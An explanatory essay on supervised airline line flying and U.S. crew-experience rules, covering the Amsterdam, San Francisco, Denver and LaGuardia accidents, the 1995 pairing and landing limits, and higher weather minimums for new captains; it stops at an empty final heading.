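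The first officer was flying. He had about 4,000 hours from the Turkish Air Force, had earned his 737 type rating two months earlier, and was on his 17th supervised flight. He had never flown to Amsterdam. The captain, who was also his instructor, had held the rating for about thirteen years. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists 10,885 hours on the type for the captain and 44 for the first officer. If the figure of 44 hours is right, the first officer had already passed the American minimum of 25, and a check pilot in the United States could have signed him off before this flight.

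According to the Dutch Safety Board, the trouble began when the left of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, wrongly showed minus 8 feet. The automatic throttle used that reading, so during the approach it reduced the engines to idle as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which was correct, so it kept following the descent path and raised the nose to stay on it. The aircraft steadily lost speed.

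For a while this looked normal, because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the usual path and it had to slow down and descend anyway. At about 750 feet, the speed fell below the 144 knots the crew had selected. The crew did not react for 24 seconds, until a device called the stick shaker vibrated the control columns to warn that the wings were close to losing lift.

All three pilots were busy. The captain was reading the landing checklist aloud, one item at a time, for the first officer to answer. The Board thought this made sense as training but was not an obvious choice so late in the approach, and that instructing had plausibly distracted the captain from watching the speed. The safety pilot had pointed out the altimeter fault earlier, but in the last seconds he was telling the cabin crew to prepare for landing. The Board concluded that the safety pilot system had not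 worked well enough on this flight. It could not establish whether the captain had agreed specific tasks with the safety pilot before departure.

An extra observer is useful only while watching the instruments, and here the captain gave the observer another job just when the observer was most needed.

The airline also had a procedure that applied whether or not anyone noticed the speed. In that day's poor visibility, it required a crew to go around if they had not finished preparing for landing by 1,000 feet. This crew had not finished but continued the approach, and neither the first officer nor the safety pilot questioned it. The Board suggested that they had complete faith in the captain's judgment, and noted that a go-around would have been a good lesson for the trainee.

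The recovery failed partly because a supervising captain was there to take over. When the stick shaker started, the first officer almost certainly pushed the thrust levers forward within a second, as he should have. The captain called out that he had control, and the first officer apparently let go. The automatic throttle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. Someone switched it off, but the levers stayed at idle for another seven seconds. By the time full power came, the aircraft needed 500 to 800 feet to recover and had about 350. Simulator tests showed that immediate full power would have saved it.

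The trainee may have been better prepared for this emergency than the captain instructing him. He had practiced the recovery during his recent type training. The captain had last practiced it about thirteen years earlier, because European rules did not require pilots to repeat the exercise. Taking control is a supervisor's main protection against a trainee's mistake, but it can also interrupt a trainee who is doing the right thing.

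The Board blamed a combination of the altimeter fault, the angle of the approach, the unfinished checklist and the crew's failure to monitor their speed. It did not regard supervision as the sole cause. Its eleven recommendations included regular stall-recovery practice for pilots and a more reliable altimeter system from Boeing, but no changes to supervised line flying itself.

### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

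On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying, Lee Kang Kuk, was new to the 777, and an instructor was supervising him.

The weather did not force the crew to rely on instruments. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing* reports that Lee told investigators he had still felt stressed about landing by eye at an unfamiliar airport while some of the runway's systems were out of service because of construction. A supervisor can plan around a worry like that, for example by taking the landing, but only if the trainee mentions it in time.

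The aircraft began its approach too high. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) reported that the pilots corrected the height but accidentally switched off the automatic throttle's control of speed. The aircraft then slowed and sank below the proper path. The Flight Safety Foundation lists other warning signs, including idle thrust levers and too fast a descent. By the time the crew decided to go around, the aircraft could no longer climb away.

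The NTSB's finding of probable cause was that the pilot flying accidentally disconnected the speed control, and that the crew as a whole managed the descent badly, did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and were slow to go around after they knew the aircraft was too low and too slow. An instructor is part of the crew, so the finding covers the instructor as well as the trainee. The delay matters most for supervision, because an instructor should order a go-around when the trainee has not.

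In Amsterdam a bad sensor made the automatic throttle cut the power, and in San Francisco a pilot's action made it stop controlling the speed. Both crews relied on it for too long. The Dutch investigators cited British research from 2004, which found that people have more trouble noticing faults in automation that usually works. An instructor with thousands of hours on a type has seen the throttle work many times, and so may find its rare failures harder to notice.

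## Limits on who flies together and who makes the landing

After a check pilot signs off a new first officer, the first officer flies with an ordinary captain, who may have started the job only weeks earlier. Before 1995, no federal rule stopped an American airline from pairing two such pilots, or stopped the captain from letting the first officer take off in a snowstorm. The FAA limited both practices after accidents at Denver in 1987 and New York in 1989.

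### Continental Airlines Flight 1713

On November 15, 1987, a Continental DC-9 bound for Boise crashed just after takeoff from Denver, killing 28 of the 82 people on board, including both pilots. According to the NTSB's *Crash after takeoff due to icing, Continental Airlines, Inc., Flight 1713* (1987), the captain had joined the airline in 1969 and had about 6,000 hours as a pilot, but only 33 as a DC-9 captain and 133 as a DC-9 first officer. The first officer had 3,186 hours, but just 36 in the DC-9, and he had never flown another jet.

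He had also been off duty for 24 days. He was on reserve, so Denver's chief pilot "bought" the trip from a more senior pilot and gave it to him to help keep his skills up. The captain was starting only his third trip in command of that type of aircraft.

It was snowing, and the runway visual range was 2,000 feet. The captain let the first officer make the takeoff and intended to make the landing himself when they returned to Denver. They waited about 27 minutes after deicing. The airline's manual required another inspection of the aircraft's surfaces after 20 minutes in snow, but neither pilot looked at the wings. The first officer then raised the nose at more than six degrees a second, about twice the recommended rate. The NTSB calculated that 0.03 inch of ice would have cut the wing's maximum lift by about 20 percent. Part of the wing stalled, and the aircraft rolled left into the ground.

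The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to have the aircraft deiced again, which led to ice on the wings and a loss of control during the rapid takeoff rotation. Contributing factors included the lack of regulatory or management controls on newly qualified crews and confusion between pilots and controllers, which lengthened the wait. The NTSB thought a captain with more time in the DC-9 might have noticed the nose rising too fast, blocked the control column and let the speed build. It also thought the captain should have made the takeoff himself and let the first officer fly the rest of the way to Boise.

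The first officer had problems besides inexperience, and another pilot with 36 hours might have raised the nose normally. In a simulator two months earlier, he had lost control with one engine out, and the instructor had to step in. A previous employer had dismissed him after he failed a flight check, but Continental's background check described his work there as "very good." The captain had no way of knowing this history, as the two had never flown together.

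The NTSB still concluded that the pairing was a factor. It said both pilots had shown they were competent, but their inexperience in their positions had affected their decisions. It recommended that the FAA set minimum experience levels for captains and first officers and forbid flights on which both pilots fell below those levels.

### USAir Flight 5050

On September 20, 1989, a USAir Boeing 737-400 ran off the end of a wet runway at New York's LaGuardia Airport and into Bowery Bay after the captain abandoned the takeoff. Two of the 63 people on board died. According to the NTSB's *USAir, Inc., Boeing 737-400, LaGuardia Airport, Flushing, New York*, the captain had about 2,625 hours in 737s but about 140 as captain of the 737-400. The first officer had 8.2 hours in the type. During his supervised flying, he had watched twelve landings from the observer's seat and made two himself, and his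 line check added three more.

That check was on August 12, 39 days earlier, and he had not flown since. The captain had flown the first trip of the day, from Baltimore, so it was the first officer's turn to fly. The FAA later noted that this was his first unsupervised airline takeoff in a 737. Neither USAir nor the government had a rule about which pilot should make the takeoff.

The crew began the takeoff with the rudder trim, which sets the rudder's resting position, almost fully to the left. The first officer pressed the wrong button for the automatic throttle, and the captain took over setting the power. As the aircraft drifted left, the captain helped steer with the nosewheel. The voice recorder then picked up him saying "got the steering." He testified that he had said, "You've got the steering," but the first officer thought he had heard "I've got the steering" and began to ease off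 the right rudder pedal. About five seconds later, at roughly 130 knots, the captain abandoned the takeoff. The aircraft was still moving at 34 knots when it left the runway.

The NTSB found that the captain had failed to notice the rudder setting before takeoff, and had then failed to use his authority in time, either to reject the takeoff or to take enough control to continue it. The NTSB discussed crew pairing as a safety issue, and later told the FAA that the 1995 rule effectively met its recommendations from both accidents.

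### How seniority put new pilots together

The bidding system that leaves new pilots on reserve also tends to pair them with each other. Captains usually bid against other captains, and first officers against other first officers, so a senior first officer who accepts promotion moves to the bottom of the captains' list. Experienced captains and first officers often avoid the same trips, which leaves the newest pilots in each group to fly them together. The FAA recognized this effect, and the NTSB thought the industry's rapid growth had made it worse, because pilots were moving into more responsible positions with less experience than before.

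The FAA at first only advised airlines against pairing inexperienced pilots. After three commuter airline accidents in 1985 and 1986, it had its inspectors caution commuter airlines about the practice. In January 1988, two months after the Denver accident, it gave similar advice to the larger airlines. The LaGuardia accident happened 20 months later.

A joint committee of government and industry recommended mandatory limits in 1990. The FAA proposed them in 1993 and issued the final rule in April 1995. The Air Transport Association argued that the 1988 bulletin already provided effective guidance. The FAA replied that the bulletin was voluntary and had always been an interim measure.

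### What section 121.438 requires

The rule has two parts, one about who handles the controls and one about who may fly together. LegalFix's online copy of the regulation, *Pilot operating limitations and pairing requirements*, matches the wording the FAA adopted in 1995.

The first part applies when the first officer has fewer than 100 hours as a first officer on the type in Part 121 operations. An ordinary captain must then make every takeoff and landing in any of these situations:

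- The FAA or the airline has designated the airport as a special airport.
- The latest weather report gives a prevailing visibility of three quarters of a mile or less.
- The runway visual range is 4,000 feet or less.
- The runway has water, snow, slush or similar conditions that may adversely affect the aircraft's performance.
- Reports describe the braking action on the runway as less than "good."
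- The crosswind component is more than 15 knots.
- There are reports of windshear in the vicinity of the airport.
- The captain thinks it prudent to take the controls in any other condition.

The crosswind component is the part of the wind that blows straight across the runway. It equals the wind speed multiplied by the sine of the angle between the wind and the runway. A 20-knot wind at 60 degrees to the runway has a crosswind component of about 17 knots, so the captain must make the landing. At 30 degrees, the component is only 10 knots, and the new first officer may make the landing if nothing else on the list applies.

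These limits do not apply when the captain is a qualified check pilot. A new first officer can therefore land in snow or a strong crosswind during supervised line flying, but loses that permission on the first trip with an ordinary captain. The weather during the supervised hours matters, because a trainee who completes them in calm, clear conditions might not get to land in difficult ones for several more weeks.

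Under the second part, at least one of the two pilots must have 75 line hours on the type. Hours flown as captain or first officer count, including supervised hours. The pilots cannot add their hours together.

Suppose an airline rosters a captain who has flown the 737 for 30 hours as captain and 1,200 hours as first officer. The other pilot is a first officer who has just finished supervised flying and has 26 hours on the 737. The airline may pair them because the captain has 1,230 hours on the 737 in total. If there is slush on the runway at their destination, the captain must make the landing.

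Now suppose the captain has 9,000 hours in other jets but only 40 on the 737, and the first officer has 60 on the 737. The airline may not pair them because neither has reached 75 hours on that aircraft, even though they have 100 between them and this captain is far more experienced than the one in the first crew. After the first officer has flown another 15 hours on the 737 with other captains, the two may fly together.

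### Would the rule have stopped either accident?

The 75-hour requirement would have allowed both accident crews to fly together. The NTSB wanted a 100-hour threshold, counted in each pilot's own position, which would have prevented only the Denver crew from flying together.

| | Continental 1713 | USAir 5050 |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's hours on the type | 166 | About 2,625 |
| Captain's hours in command of the type | 33 | About 140 |
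| First officer's hours on the type | 36 | 8.2 |
| First officer's days without flying | 24 | 39 |
| At least one pilot with 75 hours on the type | Yes | Yes |
| At least one pilot with 100 hours in position | No | Yes |

The limits on takeoffs and landings fit the accidents better. At Denver, the visual range alone would have required the captain to make the takeoff. He might still have left ice on the wings, but the NTSB thought the first officer's rapid rotation had probably triggered the stall. Rotating at the normal rate would have left a larger margin above the stall.

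The LaGuardia case is less certain. The runway was wet, but it was grooved, and tests showed that it drained very well. Visibility was five miles. Someone applying the 1995 wording would have had to decide whether the water could adversely affect the aircraft's performance. If the captain had made the takeoff, the rudder would still have been out of position, but the pilots would have been less likely to misunderstand who was steering.

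Neither part of the rule directly limits how many days a pilot can go without flying. The FAA addressed long gaps through the separate consolidation requirement.

### The dispute over 75 hours

The FAA asked airlines and pilots whether it should raise the pairing threshold to 100 hours, and eleven commenters responded on the pairing rule. United Airlines, the Air Transport Association and the Regional Airline Association preferred 75. They conceded the number might be arbitrary but thought it would meet the FAA's aim without too much burden. Alaska Airlines also said the number seemed arbitrary, and asked whether a longer restriction would make flying any safer. It said a higher threshold would require more pilots on reserve, because schedulers would have fewer crews to choose from.

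The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, wanted 100 hours on the aircraft type in the pilot's current position, counted from the end of supervised flying. A captain promoted from first officer on the same aircraft would therefore start again from zero. The NTSB also asked for 100 hours in position, arguing that a pilot with 75 hours would not be comfortable or experienced enough to handle a problem safely.

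The FAA kept the limit at 75 hours and counted time in either seat. It said that the crew's total experience in that aircraft mattered most, and that the pairing limit would work together with longer supervision, consolidation and the restrictions on takeoffs and landings. But it cited no comparison of crews at 75 and 100 hours, and it had little basis for choosing a different number from the one the committee had given it.

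Counting time in either seat is harder to defend. Someone who has flown a 737 for years as first officer knows its systems and handling, but may never have had to decide when to take the controls from a colleague. Both accident captains had this kind of experience. The NTSB criticized the Denver captain's decisions about deicing and who should make the takeoff, and faulted the LaGuardia captain for acting too late. More hours as a first officer might not have prepared either of them for those decisions.

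Another disagreement was over whether the pairing limit should cover pilots transferring from another type of aircraft. The committee had wanted it to apply only to people training for their position for the first time. Under its version, a new captain with 25 hours on an aircraft could have flown with a transferring first officer who had 15.

The Regional Airline Association supported the exclusion, saying that the accidents had involved pilots fresh from initial training and that hundreds of thousands of pilots had changed aircraft successfully. Alaska Airlines added that these pilots already knew their employer's routes and procedures. The FAA included these pilots anyway because it wanted someone in the cockpit who knew the particular aircraft. The NTSB agreed, and was especially concerned about pilots moving to newer, more automated cockpits.

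### Who should land in bad conditions

Alaska Airlines thought the captain should decide who lands, and warned that the rule could give a difficult landing to the pilot with less experience in the aircraft. Suppose a first officer has 90 hours on an aircraft type and the captain, who has just transferred from another type, has 30. The airline may pair them because the first officer has more than 75 hours, but the captain must make the landing in a 20-knot crosswind because the first officer has fewer than 100.

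This can happen, but usually only for a short time. If the captain has fewer hours on the type than the first officer, the first officer must be the one who meets the 75-hour requirement. The landing limits stop applying once the first officer reaches 100 hours, so the problem arises between 75 and 100 hours, or about ten days of flying at the FAA's estimate of 75 hours a month. It can last longer if the FAA has waived the pairing requirement, or if a former captain on the type now flies it as a first officer.

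The FAA answered that the captain is always in control of the aircraft and that making these landings is consistent with the captain's responsibilities. That explains who should be responsible for the landing, but not who is more likely to land well. A better argument would be that the captain usually has more experience with bad weather in other aircraft. But that experience may not help with how a particular type behaves in a crosswind, which is the kind of knowledge the pairing rule is meant to ensure.

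Alaska also objected that the limits would block learning. New first officers could not land at 30 percent of its airports, or at any it served in Russia, because these were special airports. The restriction on snow and water would leave captains making all the landings from September until April or May. The airline thought this was a mistake because new pilots remembered procedures best immediately after training. It wanted the FAA to rely on reported braking action, as the committee had originally proposed, and drop the separate restriction on water, snow and slush.

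Other airlines wanted more discretion for the captain. United said operations at some special airports were "entirely unremarkable." The Air Transport Association said that if a crew made several trips to the same special airport in one day, for example, the captain should be able to let the first officer fly one of them. The pilots' union supported the rule's purpose but worried that a captain would get tired from making every takeoff and landing on a day of short flights in bad weather.

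The FAA did not accept these changes. It said that first officers could gain the experience after 100 hours and that a captain too tired to land should not be on duty. It kept both the braking restriction and the broader one on runway conditions.

I think the FAA was right not to leave the decision entirely to captains, because the captains at Denver and LaGuardia could both have made the takeoff themselves but gave it to the first officer. Both captains were new to command, and a captain needs experience to judge when a colleague is not ready. Alaska's objection about learning is stronger. A pilot who flies 100 hours without an ordinary captain ever letting them land on snow gains useful experience, but little practice at snow landings. When the restriction ends, their first such landing may be with a captain who is not trained to supervise it.

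### Costs and exceptions

The FAA estimated that the whole 1995 rule would cost $45.2 million over ten years, mostly for extra supervised hours for captains changing aircraft. It expected the pairing limit to cost only $98,800, with 76 airlines each paying $1,300 for a programmer to spend a week changing their scheduling software. The FAA assigned no cost to the limits on takeoffs and landings.

Northwest Airlines disagreed. It estimated its own costs at $3.7 million for pilots changing aircraft and $380,000 for those in initial training, partly because its union contract required it to pay pilots whose trips it gave to others. The FAA replied that airlines could avoid this with better scheduling. That was probably easier for large airlines, which averaged 620 pilots per aircraft type. Regional airlines averaged 76, and the FAA estimated that 38 percent of their pilots were subject to pairing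 limits, compared with 13 percent at major airlines.

The FAA valued preventing one accident at $92.5 million. It expected two similar accidents in the next decade without the rule and assumed the rule would prevent at least one. In present value, it estimated the benefit at $65 million and the cost at $33.4 million, although another part of the same document gives the cost as $31.3 million. On these figures, the rule would pay for itself if it had about an even chance of preventing one accident.

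The assumption that it would do so is weak. The FAA wrote that the NTSB had found pilot inexperience to be the probable cause of both accidents. But the NTSB's Denver statement lists the lack of controls on new crews as a contributing factor, and its LaGuardia statement does not mention inexperience. The pairing limit would also have allowed both crews to fly together. Still, the FAA did not need strong evidence to justify a scheduling change that it expected to cost less than $100,000. Most of the rule's expected cost was for supervised hours, which need their own justification.

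Airlines can apply to the FAA for deviations from the 75-hour requirement for a new airline, a new aircraft type or a new base, the same three situations as for consolidation. Without these exceptions, an airline could have trouble starting service, since somebody has to fly the first 75 hours. Boeing was concerned that its own pilots could no longer help airlines introduce new models. The FAA said they still could if the airline applied for a deviation.

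The regional airlines also wanted the FAA to be able to approve other circumstances. AMR Eagle, a commuter airline group, suggested an exception for daytime flights in good weather. The FAA adopted neither proposal. An exception for good weather would have made the pairing requirement more like the landing limits, but schedulers assign crews before they know the weather. The three deviations the FAA allowed cover only pairing, so even at a new airline, the captain must make the takeoffs and landings on the list until the first officer has 100 hours.

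### Europe's rule on inexperienced crews

European Union rules allow no more than one inexperienced pilot in a flight crew. Under guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, pilots who have finished a type rating or command course and its supervised flying generally still count as inexperienced until they have flown 100 hours and 10 sectors on the type within 120 days. Pilots who take longer need 150 hours and 20 sectors. National authorities can accept fewer hours or sectors in some cases, such as when an airline is new or is introducing an aircraft type.

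This is closer to what the American pilots' union wanted. The count begins after supervised flying ends, and a first officer who becomes captain must build up experience again. The Denver captain would have counted as inexperienced, so the airline could not have paired him with that first officer. The same would probably have been true of the LaGuardia captain, who had finished his supervised flying two months before the accident and, according to the NTSB, had flown only 72 hours for USAir in the last 60 days.

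The two systems differ most for newly promoted captains. In the United States, a captain who has spent years as a first officer on the same aircraft can fly with a brand-new first officer on the captain's first unsupervised day in command. In Europe, that captain would normally need an experienced first officer.

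## Higher weather minimums for new captains

An American airline may pair a newly promoted captain with a first officer who is almost as new. But until a captain has served 100 hours in command of the aircraft type, the crew must use higher landing minimums, which bar it from landing in the worst weather allowed for the airline's other crews. Pilots call a captain under this restriction a high-minimums captain.

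### How the increase works

Section 121.652 of the eCFR, *Landing weather minimums*, raises the minimums for new captains by adding 100 feet to the decision height or minimum descent altitude and half a mile, or the equivalent runway visual range, to the visibility. The raised minimums need not exceed the airport's alternate minimums, but they can never be lower than 300 feet and one mile ("300 and 1").

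Only hours in command of that type on Part 121 flights count. A first officer with 5,000 hours on the 737 starts from zero when promoted to captain, and so does a pilot who commanded 737s in an air force. The one exception is that pilots whose employer also operates large charter aircraft can count some of the employer's non-commercial flights in the same type for up to half of the 100 hours.

A dispatcher often has to name a second airport where the flight can land if it cannot reach its destination. Alternate minimums are the weather that the forecast must predict for an airport before the dispatcher can choose it. They are higher than landing minimums because the flight may have nowhere else to go. Under the FAA's *OpSpec/MSpec/LOA C055, Alternate Airport IFR Weather Minimums* (2018), a template for airlines' operations specifications, an airport with one usable approach needs an extra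 400 feet of ceiling and one mile of visibility. If the airport has approaches to two different runways, the airline takes the higher of the two approaches' landing minimums and adds 200 feet and half a mile. It rounds heights up to the next 100 feet.

The table applies these figures to two approaches. The fourth column assumes that the airport has a second approach with the same minimums.

| Published minimums | With the increase | Alternate minimums, one approach | Alternate minimums, two approaches | New captain's minimums |
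|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 feet, ½ mile | 300 feet, 1 mile | 600 feet, 1½ miles | 400 feet, 1 mile | 300 feet, 1 mile |
| 450 feet, ¾ mile | 550 feet, 1¼ miles | 900 feet, 1¾ miles | 700 feet, 1¼ miles | 550 feet, 1¼ miles |

In both cases, the new captain uses the published figures plus the increase. The cap has no effect because the template adds at least as much to the landing minimums as section 121.652 does.

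The cap can matter when an airport has several approaches of different quality. Suppose the 450-foot approach is at an airport that also has two precision approaches, each with minimums of 200 feet and half a mile. The airport's alternate minimums are then 400 feet and one mile. On a literal reading, a new captain flying the 450-foot approach needs only a quarter of a mile more visibility and no extra height, since 450 feet is already above the cap. The captain gets these lower figures because the airport has better approaches to other runways, even though the 450-foot approach is no easier to fly than it would be elsewhere.

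The floor matters when an approach's visibility minimum is below half a mile. Some basic precision approaches allow a landing with a runway visual range of 1,800 feet, about a third of a mile. Adding half a mile to that gives less than a mile, so the floor raises the requirement to one mile.

The extra 100 feet and the extra visibility together change what the captain sees. On a typical three-degree slope, an aircraft at 300 feet is about 4,800 feet short of the threshold. A captain with one mile of visibility, or 5,280 feet, should therefore be able to see the start of the runway as well as the approach lights. The new captain also has about 24 seconds before touchdown instead of 16, which leaves more time to notice that the aircraft is drifting or too fast.

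### What happens on the day

Suppose the only approach at a flight's destination has minimums of 200 feet and half a mile, and the forecast visibility at arrival is three quarters of a mile. The dispatcher can release the flight if the captain is experienced.

An hour before departure, the captain falls ill, and the airline calls in a reserve captain with 30 hours in command of the type. The aircraft and the weather are the same, but this captain needs one mile of visibility, so the flight must wait for a better forecast or another captain. The rule is awkward because the captains an airline calls at short notice are often its newest.

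The limit depends on the captain, regardless of who makes the landing, so replacing the first officer would not help. The airline could solve the problem by giving command to a second captain who has enough hours.

Under the same wording, the check pilot's minimums apply during supervised line flying, so a trainee captain can fly an approach to 200 feet one week and have to stop descending at 300 feet the next, after qualifying.

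#### Exemption 3585

The gap between new and experienced captains widens at airlines that hold Exemption 3585. An exemption is the FAA's permission for a particular operator to deviate from a rule. This one lets a dispatcher release a flight when the forecast is below the destination's minimums, as long as the forecast visibility is at least half the minimum for the approach the crew expects to use. If that approach requires half a mile, the flight can leave with a forecast of a quarter of a mile.

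In February 2010, the FAA office that oversaw Mesaba Airlines asked the agency's lawyers whether the airline could use the exemption with high-minimums captains. *Legal Interpretation of Application of Exemption 3585 to 14 C.F.R. §121.613* (Pardo, 2010) said it could not. The exemption gave relief from the dispatch rule but did not mention section 121.652, and the FAA reads exemptions narrowly. A new captain's flight therefore still needed a forecast that met the higher minimums.

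Pardo used the same reasoning for circling approaches, in which a pilot descends toward one runway and then maneuvers by eye to land on another. On these approaches, Mesaba had to meet minimums for both cloud base height and visibility. The exemption covered only visibility, so the cloud minimum still applied at dispatch.

On the half-mile approach, an experienced captain can leave with a forecast of a quarter of a mile, while a new captain at the same airline needs a forecast of one mile. The memorandum gives no evidence that new captains are less safe when they leave on a poor forecast, because it deals only with what the exemption covered. It also includes instructions for requesting an amendment.

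#### Worsening weather and diversions

A forecast can meet the higher minimums at departure and still turn out to be wrong. If the reported visibility has fallen to three quarters of a mile by the time the new captain arrives, other crews can still land using an approach with a half-mile minimum, but the new captain has to hold or divert. This affects both the airline and its passengers, who may miss a connection or spend the night in the wrong city. In an emergency, the new captain can still land below the higher minimums.

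The captain's minimums at an alternate airport are less clear. The increase applies at "regular, provisional, or refueling airports," and alternates are not on the list. Minimums may "in no event" be less than 300 feet and one mile, but the rule doesn't name the airports where this floor applies. The ambiguity makes no difference for an approach with minimums of 200 feet and half a mile, because the captain needs 300 feet and one mile either way.

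For the 450-foot approach, the captain needs 450 feet and one mile if the increase does not apply at an alternate, or 550 feet and a mile and a quarter if it does. The list omits alternates, which supports using the lower figures, but a cautious captain would use the higher ones when fuel allowed.

### Why check pilots lost their discretion

The increase began as a standard limitation in airlines' operations specifications. The limitation already added 100 feet and half a mile to the minimums for captains with fewer than 100 hours in command of a type, but a company check pilot could end it early by certifying that the captain was ready for the normal minimums.

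This discretion was sensible in principle, because a check pilot who has watched a captain fly several approaches knows things that a logbook cannot show. But the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was then called, found that airlines differed widely in how they decided that a captain was ready. Its *IFR Landing Minimums for Pilots With Less Than 100 Hours* (1961) reports that check pilots had released some captains after "only a small fraction" of the 100 hours.

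The agency proposed a regulation in April 1960 and issued it a year later, to take effect on May 23, 1961. The airlines thought the existing system was basically sound, but most comments supported a regulation. Most also said that check pilots should have no power to shorten the restriction, and the final rule gave them none.

Some commenters also wanted captains to get credit for previous experience, overall proficiency, knowledge of the airport, and approaches and landings in the new aircraft. The Federal Aviation Agency thought these suggestions had merit but rejected them. It argued that there could be too many factors to consider, and that converting each into flight hours would be difficult enough to make the rule less effective.

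A complicated formula would be hard to justify. It would have to convert experience, such as fifty landings at Chicago, into a number of hours. Any number would be arbitrary, and airlines would have a reason to argue for a generous one. A dispatcher can easily check a logbook total at five in the morning, and an inspector can verify it afterward.

The evidence for the 100-hour figure is much weaker. The Federal Aviation Agency reasoned that landing in the lowest permitted weather demands the greatest familiarity with an aircraft's controls, instruments and performance, and stated that a captain needs 100 hours to achieve it. It gave no comparison of captains at 50, 100 and 200 hours. It also did not report that any captain released early had an accident, so the investigation showed that airlines applied the standard inconsistently, but not that the early releases had caused harm.

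The agency could have kept the discretion and set a stricter standard for its use, such as a minimum number of approaches in poor weather. Instead, it removed the discretion, which it could not easily supervise. The early consolidation signatures that Vyhnalek described in 2018 suggest that the concern was reasonable.

Check pilots can still use their judgment to require extra hours of supervised line flying, but not to waive any. Before 1961, a check pilot's judgment could replace the hours needed for lower minimums, which made it much more valuable to an airline trying to keep its schedule.

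Section 121.652 lifts the restriction automatically at 100 hours, without requiring anyone to certify that the captain is ready for worse weather. A captain who has struggled with instrument approaches gets the lower minimums at the same point as one who flies them well, unless the captain fails a regular check or the airline intervenes.

#### Which airlines and flights the limit covered

In a second amendment with the same title, the Federal Aviation Agency also applied the limit to all large aircraft flown by irregular air carriers, which had no regular published schedule. Some of these carriers had never had the limit in their operating certificates. The agency said it was considering a similar rule for their small, high-performance aircraft.

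The 1961 rules covered only landings, and so does the current rule. At Denver in 1987, the Continental captain had 33 hours in command of the DC-9, which made him a high-minimums captain. He would have needed a mile of visibility to land there in normal operations, but Section 121.652 did not stop him from letting the first officer take off in much worse weather. The LaGuardia captain had more than 100 hours in command, so the restriction no longer applied to him.

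### Veteran captains and first-time captains

Seven years after rejecting credit for landings, the agency partly reversed its decision, reasoning that captains on short routes gain experience faster than captains on long ones. The FAA (1968) had therefore proposed letting any captain replace up to 50 of the 100 hours with landings, each landing replacing one hour.

Several commenters objected to giving the credit to pilots who had never commanded an airliner. They argued that these pilots needed the full 100 hours no matter how many landings they made, because they were learning the duties of command as well as a new aircraft. The FAA agreed and limited the credit to captains who already had at least 100 hours in command of another type under Part 121.

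The table shows when two hypothetical captains who start commanding the 737 on the same day could use normal minimums. The first has commanded Airbus jets at an airline for ten years and has just changed aircraft. The second has flown the 737 for eight years as a first officer and has just been promoted. The table assumes that every landing on the first captain's flights counts.

| Length of each flight | Veteran captain, new to the 737 | First-time captain |
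|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 flights (50 hours) | 100 flights (100 hours) |
| 3 hours | 25 flights (75 hours) | 34 flights (102 hours) |
| 10 hours | 10 flights (100 hours) | 10 flights (100 hours) |

On short flights, the credit halves the veteran's wait. At 75 flying hours a month, the restriction would end after about 20 days for the veteran and about 40 for the first-time captain. On ten-hour flights, the credit doesn't shorten the wait. After nine flights the veteran has 90 hours and 9 landings, one short of the required 100, and the tenth flight brings the hours alone to 100.

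The regulation does not specify whether the captain must personally make each landing. If only the captain's own landings counted and the two pilots took turns landing, the veteran would need 67 one-hour flights instead of 50.

The first-time captain knows the 737 far better than the veteran does, yet waits longer. This makes more sense if the hardest part of a low approach is deciding whether to continue, since the veteran has made that decision many times in another aircraft. The 1961 explanation, which implied that only familiarity with the aircraft mattered, does little to account for the longer wait. In its 1995 pairing rule, the FAA did the opposite and counted hours in either seat.

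#### No credit for flying in bad weather

Some commenters in 1968 suggested a more fundamental change, setting the requirement as a number of instrument approaches. The FAA replied that this was beyond the scope of a proposal meant only to reduce the 100 hours.

The current rule therefore does not require a captain to have flown any approaches in cloud. A pilot promoted in June could complete the hours in clear weather by mid-July and first encounter fog at 200 feet in November. By then, the pilot would have several hundred hours as captain, which must help with the general work of command. But the restriction would have postponed the first difficult landing without providing any practice for it.

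A requirement for approaches in bad weather would be hard to meet at some bases and in some seasons. Airlines could make up the missing approaches in simulators, but the FAA would then have to decide how far a simulated approach, with no real passengers or fuel problem, can replace experience in command.

#### How the floor entered the rule

The 1961 rule did not include a floor of 300 feet and one mile. The Air Line Pilots Association asked for one in its comments on the 1968 amendment, partly because the FAA had since added Category II approaches to its regulations.

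Without the floor, a new captain could have descended 100 feet lower on a Category II approach than on an ordinary one. If the Category II minimums were 100 feet and a quarter of a mile, the usual increase would have raised them only to 200 feet and three quarters of a mile. The FAA closed this gap by adding the floor and stating that Category II minimums do not apply until the captain has met the experience requirement.

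### Can equipment replace experience?

In 1995, the airlines' trade association called section 121.652 obsolete, and the FAA disagreed. Aircraft had changed since 1961. Many jets now have an autoland system, which steers the aircraft down to the runway and raises the nose just before touchdown. Others have a head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot's eyes that shows flight guidance over the view outside.

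This equipment lets experienced crews land in weather that would have kept earlier crews from landing. The FAA's *OpSpec/MSpec/LOA C060, Category II and Category III Instrument Approach and Landing Operations* (2017) includes authorizations down to a runway visual range of 300 feet for the most capable automatic systems. Without special relief, a new captain in the same aircraft needs a mile of visibility, almost 18 times as much.

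The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999), a circular on landing in very low visibility, allows some relief from the higher minimums. Under its paragraph "Credit for 'High Limit Captains,'" an airline's principal FAA inspector may authorize credit against them, consistent with exemptions the FAA has granted for Category III qualification. The paragraph refers to section 121.562, apparently a misprint for 121.652.

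Even with an autoland system on the aircraft, an airline needed both an exemption and its inspector's approval to lift the restriction. The circular was not sufficient by itself because it states that it does not change regulatory requirements.

The relief is harder to find in later documents. The 2017 template requires both pilots to complete the airline's approved training and to qualify with a check pilot or FAA inspector, but its version for Part 121 airlines does not mention credit for high-minimums captains. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) replaced the 1999 circular for the approvals it covered, and its chapter on crew qualification has no heading for these captains either. These omissions don't prove that the FAA stopped granting exemptions, because exemptions are separate documents.

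#### What the machine does and what the captain still does

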